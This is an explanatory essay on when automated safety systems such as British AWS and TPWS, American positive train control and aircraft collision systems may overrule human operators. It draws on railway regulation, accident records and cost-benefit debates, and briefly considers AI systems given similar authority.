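# When automated systems should be allowed to overrule human operators

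## What does it mean for a machine to overrule its operator?

A machine overrules its operator when it blocks or counteracts what the operator is doing or failing to do. A train does this when it brakes automatically after its driver has missed a red signal, a combat aircraft does it when it pulls up by itself because its pilot is flying at a hillside, and a hospital pump does it when it will not run above a fixed dose. In each case a person is in charge of the equipment, but for a while the equipment does something that the person did not choose.

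The railway industry has debated since the 1920s when a machine should be allowed to take control of the brakes from a driver, and it has kept unusually good records of the results. The same question has come up with cars and aircraft, and in medicine and finance. It now applies to AI systems too, because their developers are giving them the ability to take actions as well as answer questions.

### Why trains need protection

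By the time a train driver can see something on the track, it is often already too close for the train to stop, as the website Practical Engineering (2023) points out. The State of Connecticut's *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing and Trespasser Awareness Safety* gives the stopping distance of an average freight train at 55 mph as a mile to a mile and a half, compared with about 200 feet for a car at the same speed.

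Drivers of fast trains therefore rely on signals. One signal warns that the next may be red, and the driver starts braking before the next one is in view. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, explains in *Train Protection Systems* (2024) that the British legal duty to have automatic braking does not extend to stretches where trains run slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see in clear weather.

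This arrangement depends on the driver noticing and obeying every signal. When a train passes a stop signal without permission, railways call it a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. Most SPADs do no harm. According to ORR's *Signals passed at danger*, the driver has usually misjudged the braking slightly, and the train stops within the "overlap", a clear stretch of track beyond the signal, usually 183 metres long.

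On 19 June 2026, a London-bound train from Corby passed a red signal at 58 mph near Elstow, in Bedfordshire. *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* (White, 2026) says the Rail Accident Investigation Branch has so far established that the train accelerated further, braked ten seconds before impact, and hit a stationary train. Its driver died, and more than 160 of an estimated 257 people on board were hurt. A year earlier, ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) had recorded that no signal passed at danger (SPAD) had caused a death on the main line since new safety regulations came in after 1999.

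Several kinds of equipment exist to catch a missed signal:

- The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which is British, sounds a horn in the cab as the train nears any signal that is not green, and brakes the train only if the driver does not acknowledge the horn.
- The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), also British, brakes a train at chosen places if it passes a red signal or approaches too fast.
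- Automatic train protection (ATP) is the general name for systems that supervise a train's speed continuously.
- The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the European standard for signalling shown in the cab, with ATP built in.
- Positive train control (PTC) is the American name for the automatic braking systems that the law requires on many main lines in the United States.

Britain will use both TPWS and ETCS for a long time, because an industry strategy reported in Railway Gazette spreads the change from TPWS to ETCS over 30 years.

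### The ladder of authority

Machines that assist an operator differ greatly in how much power they have over the outcome. They can be ranked in five levels, from least to most power: inform, warn, resist, act or block, and lock out.

A machine that only provides information leaves the operator to decide and act. Some British trains carry a Driver Advisory System, which gives the driver real-time information. In *Adaptive Automation*, the risk engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2003) describes a similar aircraft display that colours terrain red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft.

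A warning, such as the AWS horn, also demands a response from the operator. In aircraft, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) calls out an instruction such as "climb" when it predicts a mid-air collision, and the pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself. It produces some unnecessary instructions, and pilots who are sure that one is wrong may disregard it.

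A machine resists its operator when it pushes back but the operator can still overcome it. Lane-keeping systems in cars detect the white lines and apply a turning force to the steering, towards the middle of the lane. A driver who means to leave the lane turns the wheel against that force. Railway examples are harder to find. The closest is probably the AWS brake, which comes on after the warning horn unless the driver presses a button. The driver can always keep the train moving, but has to act deliberately to do so.

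When a machine acts or blocks an action, it decides in place of the operator. TPWS and ATP do this when they apply the brakes. Inagaki's aviation example is a ground collision system for combat aircraft. It first gives a "pull-up" warning, and if the pilot pulls up aggressively, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre.

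The top rung, lock out, removes an option before anyone tries to use it. Railway interlocking, which began as a mechanism of levers and bars, prevents a signaller from setting up two incompatible train movements. The hospital pump with a fixed maximum dose works the same way. Lock out is the most complete form of overruling on the ladder, though this is easy to forget because there is no visible conflict.

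The same system can intervene at several levels in turn. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a pre-crash system for cars that tightens the seat belt and sounds a warning when the car approaches the vehicle ahead too fast, then brakes if the driver is late to brake.

A machine overrules its operator when it resists them. What matters most to the operator is whether they can overcome that resistance. They can overcome soft protection by deliberate effort, but they cannot cancel hard protection while it lasts. A train driver, for example, cannot cancel a TPWS brake application in progress, but can reset the equipment once the train has stopped. ORR warns of drivers who "reset and go", carrying on without the signaller's authority. Isolating a system, unlike resetting it, means switching the protection off so that it cannot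 intervene at all.

The technical literature also uses an older ten-level scale, devised by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that ranks how a human and a computer share a decision. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Inagaki holds that the human has final authority only up to level 5. By that test, the driver lacks final authority over the AWS brake, because it allows only a few moments to object, even though one press of a button defeats it. The scale and the ladder measure different things, so a soft system can still act without waiting for the human's approval.

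### Acting for an operator and blocking one

A machine may overrule an operator for failing to act or for acting wrongly. Inagaki draws this distinction by sorting the actions open to a driver at any moment into those the situation requires, those it permits and those it rules out. The machine performs a required action the driver has omitted, or blocks a forbidden one the driver is carrying out.

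The difference matters because the machine has different evidence about the person in each case. An operator who does nothing may be asleep, distracted or ill, or may have correctly decided that nothing needed doing. These look alike from outside, so AWS requires a button press as a small sign of attention and treats the operator as unresponsive only if the press doesn't come. An operator who is acting has already given that sign. To block such a person, the designer has to believe that the machine's assessment of the situation will be better than that of someone who is awake and has made a choice.

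A machine can overrule its operator and still serve the operator's purpose. In 1995 a Boeing 757 flew into high ground near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had responded at once to a ground proximity alert by applying maximum thrust, but they did not retract the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft, which they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract the brakes could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Such a mechanism would have undone the pilots' earlier setting to carry out their latest intention. Few people would object to that, and it is much easier to justify than blocking the latest intention itself.

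On a railway, supplying an action the driver has omitted and blocking one the driver is taking often happen together. An automatic brake on the Corby train, as it accelerated beyond the red signal, would have supplied the missing braking and opposed the power the driver was applying. Blocking is also easier to justify on a railway than in most places, because a red signal leaves the driver no judgement to make. The law requires the brakes to come on when a train passes a signal "without authority". ORR reads those words as allowing a driver to pass a stop signal once someone else has authorised it, so the driver's own belief that the line is clear is not enough.

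### Two errors and a safe state

A machine that can overrule its operator can fail in two ways. It can miss an intervention by staying inactive when there is danger, or make a false intervention by acting when there is no danger. A false intervention may come from a fault or from a rule that did not fit the case.

In ATP, the same setting can lead to either error. The equipment on the train uses data that include how well that train can brake. ORR explains that if someone enters too low a figure, the system forces the train to brake early and the line carries fewer trains. If the figure is too high, the system can no longer supervise speeds and stopping points safely. Changing the setting to reduce one error tends to increase the other, so the choice depends on how likely each error is and how serious its consequences would be.

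Missed interventions are harder to notice than false ones and can stay hidden until an accident. Some older TPWS equipment is not monitored in service, so if an antenna under the train is damaged, the driver gets no indication that the protection has gone. Railway engineers call any fault that leaves a dangerous condition in place a "wrong-side failure", and ORR gives the Clapham Junction accident of December 1988 as an example. A system can also miss an intervention without any fault, when the danger arises somewhere the designers never covered, such as a signal without TPWS.

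Railways have been able to tolerate false interventions partly because a machine can put a train into a safe state, a condition that is safer than carrying on. A train's safe state is standing still, so signalling engineers design equipment to halt traffic when it fails. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the combat aircraft's computer has to fly a manoeuvre instead.

A stopped train can still be in danger. ORR notes that when signalling fails and trains halt, staff get them moving again through "degraded" working, which depends on people following procedures and communicating well, with few engineering controls to back them up. At Elstow, a train stopped because of a false intervention, when a fault in its AWS applied the brakes. Railnews (2026) reports that the track circuit, which detects trains electrically, then showed the section as occupied, and the interlocking turned the signal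 behind the train red. From then on, the safety of everyone aboard depended on the next driver, or a device in the next train, responding to that signal. Investigators have not yet explained why the Corby train passed it.

### What a grant of authority has to settle

Anyone who gives a machine the power to overrule its operator must decide what triggers an intervention, what the machine may then do, how the intervention ends, and who checks the arrangement. The first two decisions make up the machine's mandate.

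British rules on train protection cover when the system may overrule the driver, what it may do, and how the train may proceed afterwards. The 1999 regulations define excessive speed on the approach to a stop signal as a speed that would prevent the train from stopping there. They require protection before a speed restriction only where trains may approach at 60 mph or more and would have to slow by at least a third. The system is permitted to apply the brakes. Once the train has stopped, the driver needs the signaller's authority to continue. If that means running with reduced protection, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) advises the signaller to state how far and for how long. Railway operators may not start using substantially changed signalling until ORR has reissued their safety certificate. ORR can also exempt a railway from the duty to have train protection, but only in writing, and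 it can revoke the exemption at any time.

Regulators may allow a machine to do less than the technology makes possible. When Inagaki wrote in 2011, Japanese cars had pre-crash braking that could reduce the damage from a collision but was not designed to avoid it. The authorities feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car handled every emergency.

AI complicates the first of the four answers, the trigger. Inagaki's earlier chapter describes three kinds of trigger for handing control to a machine. The simplest is a defined event, such as a train passing a red signal, and its great advantage is that nobody has to model how the operator thinks. Another is a measurement of the operator, such as heart rate or pupil size. The most ambitious is a model of what the operator is trying to do. In one version from the late 1980s, a program compared the operator's actions with stored scripts,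 looked for a plan that would explain any actions that didn't match, and passed anything still unexplained to an error monitor. People wrote those scripts and could read them, but in a modern AI system, training on examples can replace them.

Suppose a bank lets such a system halt payments that look fraudulent. No regulation can define "looks fraudulent" as a measurable limit, as it can for a train's speed. The system relies on learned judgement, which an unusual customer or odd wording may sway either way. An inspector can run a train past a TPWS installation at a known speed and see whether the brakes come on, and the result will hold for the next train at that speed. A test of the payment system covers only the cases the tester thought of, so it is a much less reliable guide to how the system will treat the next payment. The clerk who entered the payment may also know why it looks strange,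 which is seldom true of a driver passing a red signal.

Rail regulators expect to face this too. According to Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Plan 2026 for UK Rail and Roads*, ORR planned to complete a digital safety strategy by September 2026. The strategy would set out how transport operators must include AI risks in their existing safety management systems.

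## Why were machines given the power to brake against train drivers, and did it work?

British trains had automatic brakes for decades before those brakes could overrule a driver who was awake and working normally. British Railways made the Automatic Warning System (AWS) its standard after nationalisation in 1948 (Railnews, 2026), but a driver could acknowledge its horn and still run past a red signal. In the mid-1990s, accidents caused by signals passed at danger (SPADs) led to a death every 15 months on average, according to Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective*.

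### The rejection of full protection in 1994

Pressure for a stronger system began with three fatal accidents in the winter of 1988–89. Faulty signalling caused the Clapham Junction crash in December. At Purley and Bellgrove, the following March, trains passed signals at danger. The Clapham inquiry widened its scope to cover signals passed at danger (SPADs), and recommended that British Rail test automatic train protection (ATP) and then install it. British Rail tried two systems from mainland Europe, one on high-speed trains on the Great Western main line and the other on the Chiltern suburban route. Both trials showed that ATP could work in Britain but would be difficult and expensive to fit.

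In 1994 British Rail reported that fitting ATP across the whole network would cost far too much for the benefit it would bring, and the government accepted this. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. To compare the two, analysts put a money value on preventing one death, which by 2015 was £1.8 million. ATP failed this test, but the risk from SPADs was in a band known as "tolerable", where companies must keep looking for affordable ways to reduce the danger. The government had not ruled out a cheaper system.

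British Rail and Railtrack, the new company that ran the track, looked for cheaper measures. They encouraged "defensive driving", which meant braking promptly at the first caution and approaching red signals slowly. They worked on a switch that drivers set at stations to keep the train from pulling away until they had thought about the signal. They also asked whether a device could take control when a train was about to pass a red signal. Research suggested that applying the brakes about 300 metres before the signal would avoid about 70% of the harm from SPAD accidents. This was a more modest aim than ATP's, because some trains would still reach the danger point, but a much simpler machine could achieve it.

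The machine was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It was cheap because every train already had an Automatic Warning System (AWS) box connected to its brakes, and engineers designed the TPWS box to fit the same space and use the same connection. The train also needed an antenna, a cable and a few extra cab controls, and staff could install everything in one night shift. The contractor, Redifon MEL, based the design on equipment that London Underground was using to make sure train doors opened on the correct side.

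### How TPWS stops a train

TPWS uses pairs of transmitters, called loops, fixed between the rails. Each loop sends out a radio tone, and a receiver under the train detects it. The first loop in a pair is the arming loop and the second is the trigger loop. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) sets out what happens as a train approaches a red signal:

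1. The red signal switches on two pairs of loops, one pair at the signal and the other some distance before it.
2. The train reaches the more distant pair, where the loops are between 6 and 36 metres apart. The arming loop starts a timer on the train.
3. If the train reaches the trigger loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and TPWS applies the brakes. With a timer of one second, for example, loops 20.6 metres apart would catch any train travelling faster than 46 mph.
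4. If the train is slow enough to pass the first pair but does not stop, it reaches the pair at the signal. These two loops lie side by side, and TPWS brakes any train that crosses them, whatever its speed.
5. The brakes stay on for at least a minute. Pressing the reset button does not release them any sooner.

Freight trains have a longer timer, so the same loops stop them at a lower speed. This partly makes up for their weaker brakes.

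The industry agreed that a passenger train was going "too fast" if it would have to brake at more than 6%g (6% of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 0.59 metres per second squared) to stop at the signal. It also assumed that a new train could brake at 12%g in an emergency. TPWS therefore applies the brakes when it is too late for ordinary braking but an emergency stop may still work.

Suppose a train is travelling at 75 mph, or 33.5 metres per second, when the loops trip its brakes 300 metres before a red signal. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. At 12%g, that is about 480 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, so the train stops about 180 metres past the signal. If the track is clear for 200 metres beyond the signal, the train has about 20 metres to spare.

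That margin is thin, because a train at 75 mph covers 20 metres in 0.6 seconds. The settings in use appear to leave more room. On lines where trains exceed 100 mph, the loops trip a passenger train at 46 mph. A train at that speed needs about 360 metres to stop at 6%g, so loops that match the 6%g rule would be about 60 metres further from the signal than in the example. The brakes would then have more than two seconds to build up. In trials in the late 1990s, a Thameslink train that was tripped at just above 70 mph stopped within the 183-metre overlap.

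The same formula shows the limits of the protection. The table assumes 200 metres of clear track beyond the signal and again ignores brake build-up.

| Where TPWS trips the train | Speed | Emergency braking | Distance needed | Distance available | Speed at the danger point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the signal | 46 mph | 12%g | 180 m | 200 m | Stopped |
| 300 m before | 75 mph | 12%g | 480 m | 500 m | Stopped |
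| 300 m before | 75 mph | 9%g | 640 m | 500 m | 35 mph |
| 300 m before | 100 mph | 12%g | 850 m | 500 m | 64 mph |
| 750 m before | 105 mph | 12%g | 940 m | 950 m | Stopped |

The first row shows how the two pairs of loops work together. A train that passes the distant pair just slowly enough to avoid automatic braking, and then holds its speed, can still stop in time when the pair at the signal triggers its brakes, but it may not if it speeds up between the two pairs. The last row describes TPWS+, an enhanced version with an extra pair of loops, typically 750 metres from the signal. Railtrack and its successor, Network Rail, added it at the 100 sites where fast trains posed the greatest risk.

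According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, a significant share of trains on the fastest routes have weaker brakes, which slow them at less than 12%g. An industry analysis found that adapting every existing junction signal to trains that brake at 9%g would bring only about 10p of benefit for each pound spent, so Network Rail considers such changes signal by signal.

A near miss at Didcot in August 2007, in which nobody was hurt, illustrates these limits. A high-speed train from London passed a red signal as another train was just clearing the junction ahead. TPWS worked correctly, but the train did not stop until it had run onto the other line (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2008).

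TPWS also breaks with the railway tradition that equipment should stop trains when it fails. A train has to detect a tone before TPWS will brake it, so a dead loop or a broken antenna can leave the driver unprotected. When this raised concerns during safety approval, the designers answered that a fault matters only if a driver also makes a mistake at the same place, and that the risk of both happening together was far smaller than the existing risk from SPADs.

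### The 1999 Regulations and Ladbroke Grove

Britain made train protection compulsory before the Ladbroke Grove disaster. The government laid the Railway Safety Regulations before Parliament in July 1999, giving the industry five years to fit TPWS to all trains, signals protecting junctions on passenger lines, buffer stops, and certain speed restrictions.

On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside London's Paddington station, and collided with another, killing 31 people. An early meeting to plan the installation of TPWS was due near Paddington that day. British Rail had equipped the line as part of its ATP trial, but the train that passed the signal had no ATP equipment.

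The accident came only two years after a fatal SPAD at Southall on the same route, and it reopened the argument of 1994. The Deputy Prime Minister asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to review the options. Davies concluded that Britain should adopt ETCS in the long term, but that TPWS was the best way to prevent SPAD accidents over the next 10 to 15 years, regardless of cost. This time, the simpler system was chosen because it could be working everywhere much sooner. In 2001 a joint inquiry under Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff reached a similar view, recommending that the industry continue with TPWS and fit ETCS to the main lines by 2008.

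Engineers first expected to equip about 20% of signals. Under pressure to do more, they equipped around 13,000, or 42%, and finished in 2003. The programme cost about £560 million, of which only £60 million was spent on the trains.

The long-term half of the plan has not been completed. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history of British signalling, records that the industry expected TPWS to be an interim measure, lasting until 2009 at the latest. In June 2026 engineers were still fitting ETCS on the southern part of the East Coast Main Line. ORR explains that, under the Regulations, TPWS is now the legal minimum and railways must install ATP wherever it is reasonably practicable. The cost test that stopped ATP in 1994 therefore still applies to each scheme.

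### Congress requires positive train control

The United States went straight to the more ambitious kind of system, positive train control (PTC). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had recommended automatic braking for years, but Congress did not mandate PTC until weeks after a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The NTSB found that the commuter train's driver had missed a red signal while sending text messages.

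Positive train control (PTC) uses satellite positioning, trackside sensors and radio to work out where a train is and whether it must stop or slow down. It can brake a train to prevent a collision, a derailment caused by excessive speed, or entry into a section of track where people are working. Congress set a 2015 deadline for installing PTC and extended it twice. Funk (2023), in *Norfolk Southern’s fiery Ohio derailment made railroad safety an issue*, puts the cost at roughly $15 billion over 12 years.

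Shepardson (2020) reported in *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline* that by the end of 2020 the system was running on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has since put the total at nearly 59,000 miles. That is only just over 40% of the network, covering the main freight routes, according to *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* by Rush and Moscoso (2026), who work for the railroads' trade association.

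PTC would almost certainly have failed the British cost test. The NTSB has counted more than 150 crashes since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, or about three a year. If PTC prevented three crashes a year for 25 years, the installation alone would have cost about $200 million per crash. At the British value of £1.8 million per death, preventing even a crash as deadly as Chatsworth would justify spending only about £45 million, plus something for damage and injuries. This calculation is rough, but the gap is so wide that refining it probably wouldn't change the answer. Congress gave machines this power without requiring the benefits to exceed the cost, while Britain looked for the cheapest machine that would remove most of the risk.

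PTC has gaps of its own. In 2023 the NTSB complained that it too often imposes a low speed limit and then relies on the driver to stop in time. It also has difficulty preventing rear-end collisions, partly because it does not track train length and so cannot locate the rear of the train ahead. It cannot detect a car or a person on the line. Crews have to disable it for some shunting movements, and the reminder to switch it back on may come only after several miles.

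### Did it work?

The most direct British evidence is that, by the end of 2014, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) had stopped the train in 929 SPADs (signals passed at danger) where the driver had taken no action to stop it. Over the previous ten years this happened about once every five days. In 41 of these cases the driver then reset the equipment and carried on without permission, which could undo the protection.

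TPWS has also proved reliable. Between January 2002 and April 2013, there were 1,770 SPADs in which it should have applied the brakes, including cases where the driver was already braking. It failed to work properly in five of them. In two of those five, staff had isolated the equipment on the train after a fault, and in another a technician had wrongly removed a fuse.

These figures show that TPWS often braked when the driver had not, but not that it prevented 929 accidents, because most SPADs are harmless and many of those trains would not have hit anything. Judging how many lives TPWS saved requires looking at the accident record, which other changes at the time may also have affected.

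After Ladbroke Grove, SPADs caused no deaths until Elstow. If they had gone on causing one every 15 months, there would have been about 21 by the summer of 2026. Luck cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, but TPWS was not the only cause. The Train Protection Strategy Group credits the industry's wider effort to reduce SPADs, the fitting of TPWS at junctions, and the withdrawal of "Mark 1" carriages, an old design that protected passengers poorly in a crash.

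The available figures roughly separate the effect of better driving, which mainly reduces the number of SPADs, from that of TPWS, which mainly reduces how far a train runs past the signal. The number of SPADs was already falling before TPWS, from a peak of 881 a year in 1989 to 674 in 1999. By June 2009 it had dropped to 277, or 41% of the 1999 figure. The estimated risk from SPADs fell much further, to 11.8% of its March 2001 level. The estimate accounts for how far each train overran, how likely it was to reach another train, and what kind of carriages were involved.

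If we ignore the gap between the two starting dates, the average SPAD in 2009 carried less than a third of the risk it had carried around the turn of the century. TPWS and the new carriages can explain this part of the fall, but better driving cannot easily do so, because the comparison covers only trains that had already passed the signal. The figures do not separate the effect of TPWS from that of the carriages, though TPWS could prevent a collision, while the carriages could only make one less deadly. Some of the better driving may also be a result of TPWS, because a driver who knows that it will stop a fast approach has a reason to approach slowly.

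Rail Engineer gives TPWS at least as much credit as better driving and signalling design combined, which seems fair and may be slightly cautious. The gains were largely a one-off. Estimated risk was slightly higher at the end of 2014 than at the end of 2009, and annual SPADs rose from a low of 238 in 2012 to 291 in 2014.

The American evidence is weaker. Rush and Moscoso report that the train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but this covers accidents of every kind, and PTC was not fully installed until the end of 2020. Over the same period, the rate of accidents caused by defective track, which PTC does not address, fell by 49%. The rate for all accidents also fell by 13% between 2023 and the latest figures, well after installation was complete. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in 2023 that PTC was clearly improving safety. Given what PTC does, that is very likely true,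 but the overall accident rate cannot show how large the improvement is.

### Where the protection stopped

Recent British accidents have shown the limits of this protection. In October 2024 two passenger trains collided at Talerddig, in mid-Wales, killing one passenger. It was only the second fatal train accident in Britain since 2007, according to the *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the industry's safety body. The line already had ETCS, but the rails were slippery. An automatic brake that can overrule the driver still depends on the grip between wheel and rail.

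Elstow raises a different problem: the Regulations do not require TPWS at signals on plain line, where there is no junction and they only protect the back of the train in front. There were 17,000 to 18,000 such signals in 2015. After Ladbroke Grove, the Cullen and Uff inquiry told the industry to consider equipping them, and the industry mostly decided against it, again on cost. The estimated risk at all these signals combined was equivalent to 0.29 deaths a year, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. At £25,000 a signal, removing all of that risk would have justified equipping about 630 signals. Network Rail looked for a class of plain-line signals dangerous enough to single out, found none, and equipped a small number individually.

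The drivers' union, Aslef, said TPWS could have prevented the Elstow collision if it had been installed there, the Morning Star reported. Investigators have not yet ruled on this. They said in June that they could not tell what warning the driver had received from AWS, according to Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal*.

The arithmetic gives the union's claim some support. A train passing the signal at 58 mph and braking at 12%g would need about 290 metres to stop. The Corby train hit the other at 49 mph after about nine seconds of braking, so it must have covered nearly 200 metres while braking, plus the distance it travelled while accelerating after the signal. A TPWS train stop at the signal would have prevented the crash if the total distance from the signal was well over 290 metres and the brakes performed as assumed. Even if the distance was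 shorter, the collision would have been much slower.

One death in more than 26 years does not prove the cost calculation was wrong, because the estimate for plain-line signals already allowed for occasional deaths. But the estimate was an average over thousands of signals, and a single collision can hurt as many people as Elstow did. The American system is also weak at preventing rear-end collisions, for technical reasons. In both countries, a driver following another train may have less protection than one approaching a junction.

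## Should the operator be able to cancel the intervention?

A British train driver can press a button to prevent the Automatic Warning System (AWS) from applying the brakes, but if the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies them, the driver cannot release them for at least a minute. American regulators required automatic braking that the driver could not prevent in 1922, but two years later they allowed systems that let the driver prevent it.

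### The American rulings of 1922 and 1924

In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads, ordered 49 of them to install automatic train stops or speed control on part of their main lines by January 1925. An industry committee had proposed letting an alert driver "forestall" the automatic brake, meaning cancel it before it came on, and continue past the signal. The Commission rejected this and required the train to stop before the driver could reset the equipment and proceed.

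Some railroads objected that drivers often have good reason to pass a red signal. The Commission answered that the proposal to let drivers cancel the brake rested on an assumption that no alert driver would do so when there was danger. The driver's judgement would then decide the outcome every time, whether or not the driver knew about the danger, and the purpose of the device was to stop safety from depending on that judgement.

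The Commission reversed itself in July 1924 and let each railroad choose either arrangement. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) prints the majority's reasons, a supporting opinion by Commissioner McManamy, and a dissent by Commissioner Esch, which two others joined.

Almost all the railroad operating officers had told the Commission that it was enough to make drivers take some action to show that they were alert and knew what the signal was. They also said that braking a long freight train automatically was sometimes unsafe, and the employees' representatives agreed. McManamy added that a train might stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, where the driver could not safely climb down to release the brakes. The railroads said that without a cancel feature they would have to use speed control, which was more expensive. One estimate put the locomotive equipment for a plain train stop at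 $530, against at least $1,300 for the same type of device with speed control.

McManamy also explained why cancelling should be safe. When signals work, accidents happen because drivers fail to notice or understand them, and only rarely because they knowingly disobey. A driver who has not noticed the signal will not cancel the brake, so the train will still stop, while one who cancels must know about the danger and can deal with it under the operating rules.

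Esch replied that the Commission had unanimously rejected the same arguments two years earlier. The railroads' witnesses were thinking about keeping trains moving, and one of the most important had conceded that the feature was not desirable for safety. A driver stuck in a tunnel could break a seal in the cab and disable the device.

The majority's main evidence came from two railroads that already used train stops with a cancel feature, the Chicago & Eastern Illinois since 1914 and the Chesapeake & Ohio since 1917. Neither had reported any harm to safety. But the installations were small, covering about 105 and 21 miles of route respectively in 1921, according to Railway Signal Engineer's *Automatic Train Control Hearing Is Concluded at Washington* (1922).

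Collision figures from the 1924 decision show that such a record could prove little. In the two years to March 1924, the Commission investigated 27 collisions that followed a missed or disobeyed signal on lines with automatic signals, which totaled about 41,500 miles nationwide. At that rate, two stretches this short would have had about 0.4 such collisions over the years the record covers, even without train stops. A clean record was therefore the most likely result even if the cancel feature had made the equipment useless.

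The operating records partly support another of Esch's points, that a cancel button would not cure stops caused by faulty equipment. Over three months in 1921, the Chicago & Eastern Illinois device stopped trains correctly 156 times and wrongly 295 times within the same test area. Faults in the device or the signals caused most of the wrong stops, and drivers on that line already had the cancel feature.

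McManamy also offered the reassurance that the Commission could withdraw the feature at any time if it worked badly in practice. Some of the most informative experience came decades later, from Britain and Japan.

### What pressing the button proves

McManamy's argument depends on the assumption that a driver who misses a signal will also fail to press the button. The designers of AWS made a similar assumption, and several British collisions have shown that it can be wrong.

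The clearest record comes from the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove. Stanton and Walker's *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident* reconstructs the journey from the train's data recorder. The table shows the last four signals the driver passed.

| Signal | Colour | Sound in the cab | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN43 | Green | Chime | Accelerated to 44 mph |
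| SN63 | Double yellow | Horn | Cancelled, then braked lightly |
| SN87 | Single yellow | Horn | Cancelled, then coasted |
| SN109 | Red | Horn | Cancelled, then applied full power |

AWS uses the same horn for a red signal, a single yellow and a double yellow, which means that the second signal ahead may be red. The visual reminder in the cab did not distinguish them either, because it changed at the first horn and stayed the same through the next two. The driver had to look outside or rely on memory to know what each horn meant.

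The driver died, so nobody can be certain what went wrong. Stanton and Walker suggest a combination of errors, including misattributing the last horn. Two speed restriction signs stood just ahead of the red signal, and AWS also sounds its horn for some speed restrictions. The driver would still have passed the test of alertness that the Commission accepted in 1924, because he responded to the horn promptly. He then accelerated, apparently believing that the signal allowed it.

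Habit makes this kind of error more likely. In *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, McLeod, Walker and colleagues quote an earlier writer's warning about busy lines, where a driver may meet one yellow signal after another and have to cancel a horn at each. Cancelling can become a reflex that no longer means anything to the driver. At Purley in 1989, the driver must have cancelled two warnings before the red signal but did not brake properly until too late. The driver in the 1996 Watford Junction collision also acknowledged two warnings without braking for the signal.

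AWS was still useful despite these accidents. Investigators study its failures, but nobody records the many times the horn reminded a driver to slow down. McLeod and colleagues also cite a study of drivers' eye movements, which found that at a significant proportion of signals the driver was looking elsewhere until the horn sounded. The horn seems to have been good at getting drivers' attention, but pressing the button was a poor test of understanding because it proved only that the driver had heard the horn.

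One remedy is to require the driver to respond according to the colour of the approaching signal, rather than with a simple press, as an experimental version called Pro-Active AWS did. A driver who had mistaken a red for a yellow could then reveal the mistake, although a correct answer would still not guarantee that the driver would brake.

Japan's experience suggests that a clearer alarm would not have been enough. Japanese National Railways introduced automatic train stop (ATS) across its network after a collision at Mikawashima, in Tokyo, killed 160 people in 1962. In the early version, an alarm sounded when a train approached a red signal, and the emergency brake came on unless the driver acknowledged the alarm within five seconds. Unlike the AWS horn, this alarm sounded only for red signals. But once the driver had acknowledged it, the system did nothing more to stop the train from running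 past the signal.

In December 1988, a driver at Higashi-Nakano, also in Tokyo, acknowledged the alarm, continued past the red signal and hit a stationary train, killing himself and a passenger. Drivers on crowded city lines hear such alarms often because trains queue behind one another, and they usually stop without difficulty, so acknowledging the alarms easily becomes routine.

Both countries eventually adopted similar remedies. Drivers could still cancel the first intervention by acknowledging the warning, but new equipment near the signal would brake a train that passed it at red, whatever the driver had pressed earlier. In Britain this equipment was TPWS. Japanese railways added a second trackside transmitter to the older system, and on busier lines installed a version that continuously checks whether the train is slowing enough to stop.

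### Shady Grove and the ban on manual driving

Operators can also have too little power. Washington's Metrorail had an operator on board each automatic train to monitor it. For almost 20 years, controllers routinely let operators switch to manual driving in bad weather. In November 1995, managers banned this except in emergencies, after an unusual number of wheels developed flat spots and some evidence pointed to manual driving as the cause. NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes the crash that followed.

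On the snowy evening of 6 January 1996, train T-111 slid past the platform at Twinbrook by its full length of four cars, and then past the platform at Rockville by one car. The control system transmits a speed limit to each train at the platform, but after the second overrun the front car was beyond the section of track where the train could receive it. The train defaulted to 75 mph, the highest speed available on that stretch, instead of 59 mph.

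The operator noticed the speed and reported it by radio. The controller told the operator to stay in automatic. A second controller said he had already asked the superintendent several times that evening to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. The first controller later told investigators that he did not feel he had an emergency in which he could step in and "put my job on the line". The train ran through Shady Grove station and hit a parked train at 22 to 29 mph, killing the operator.

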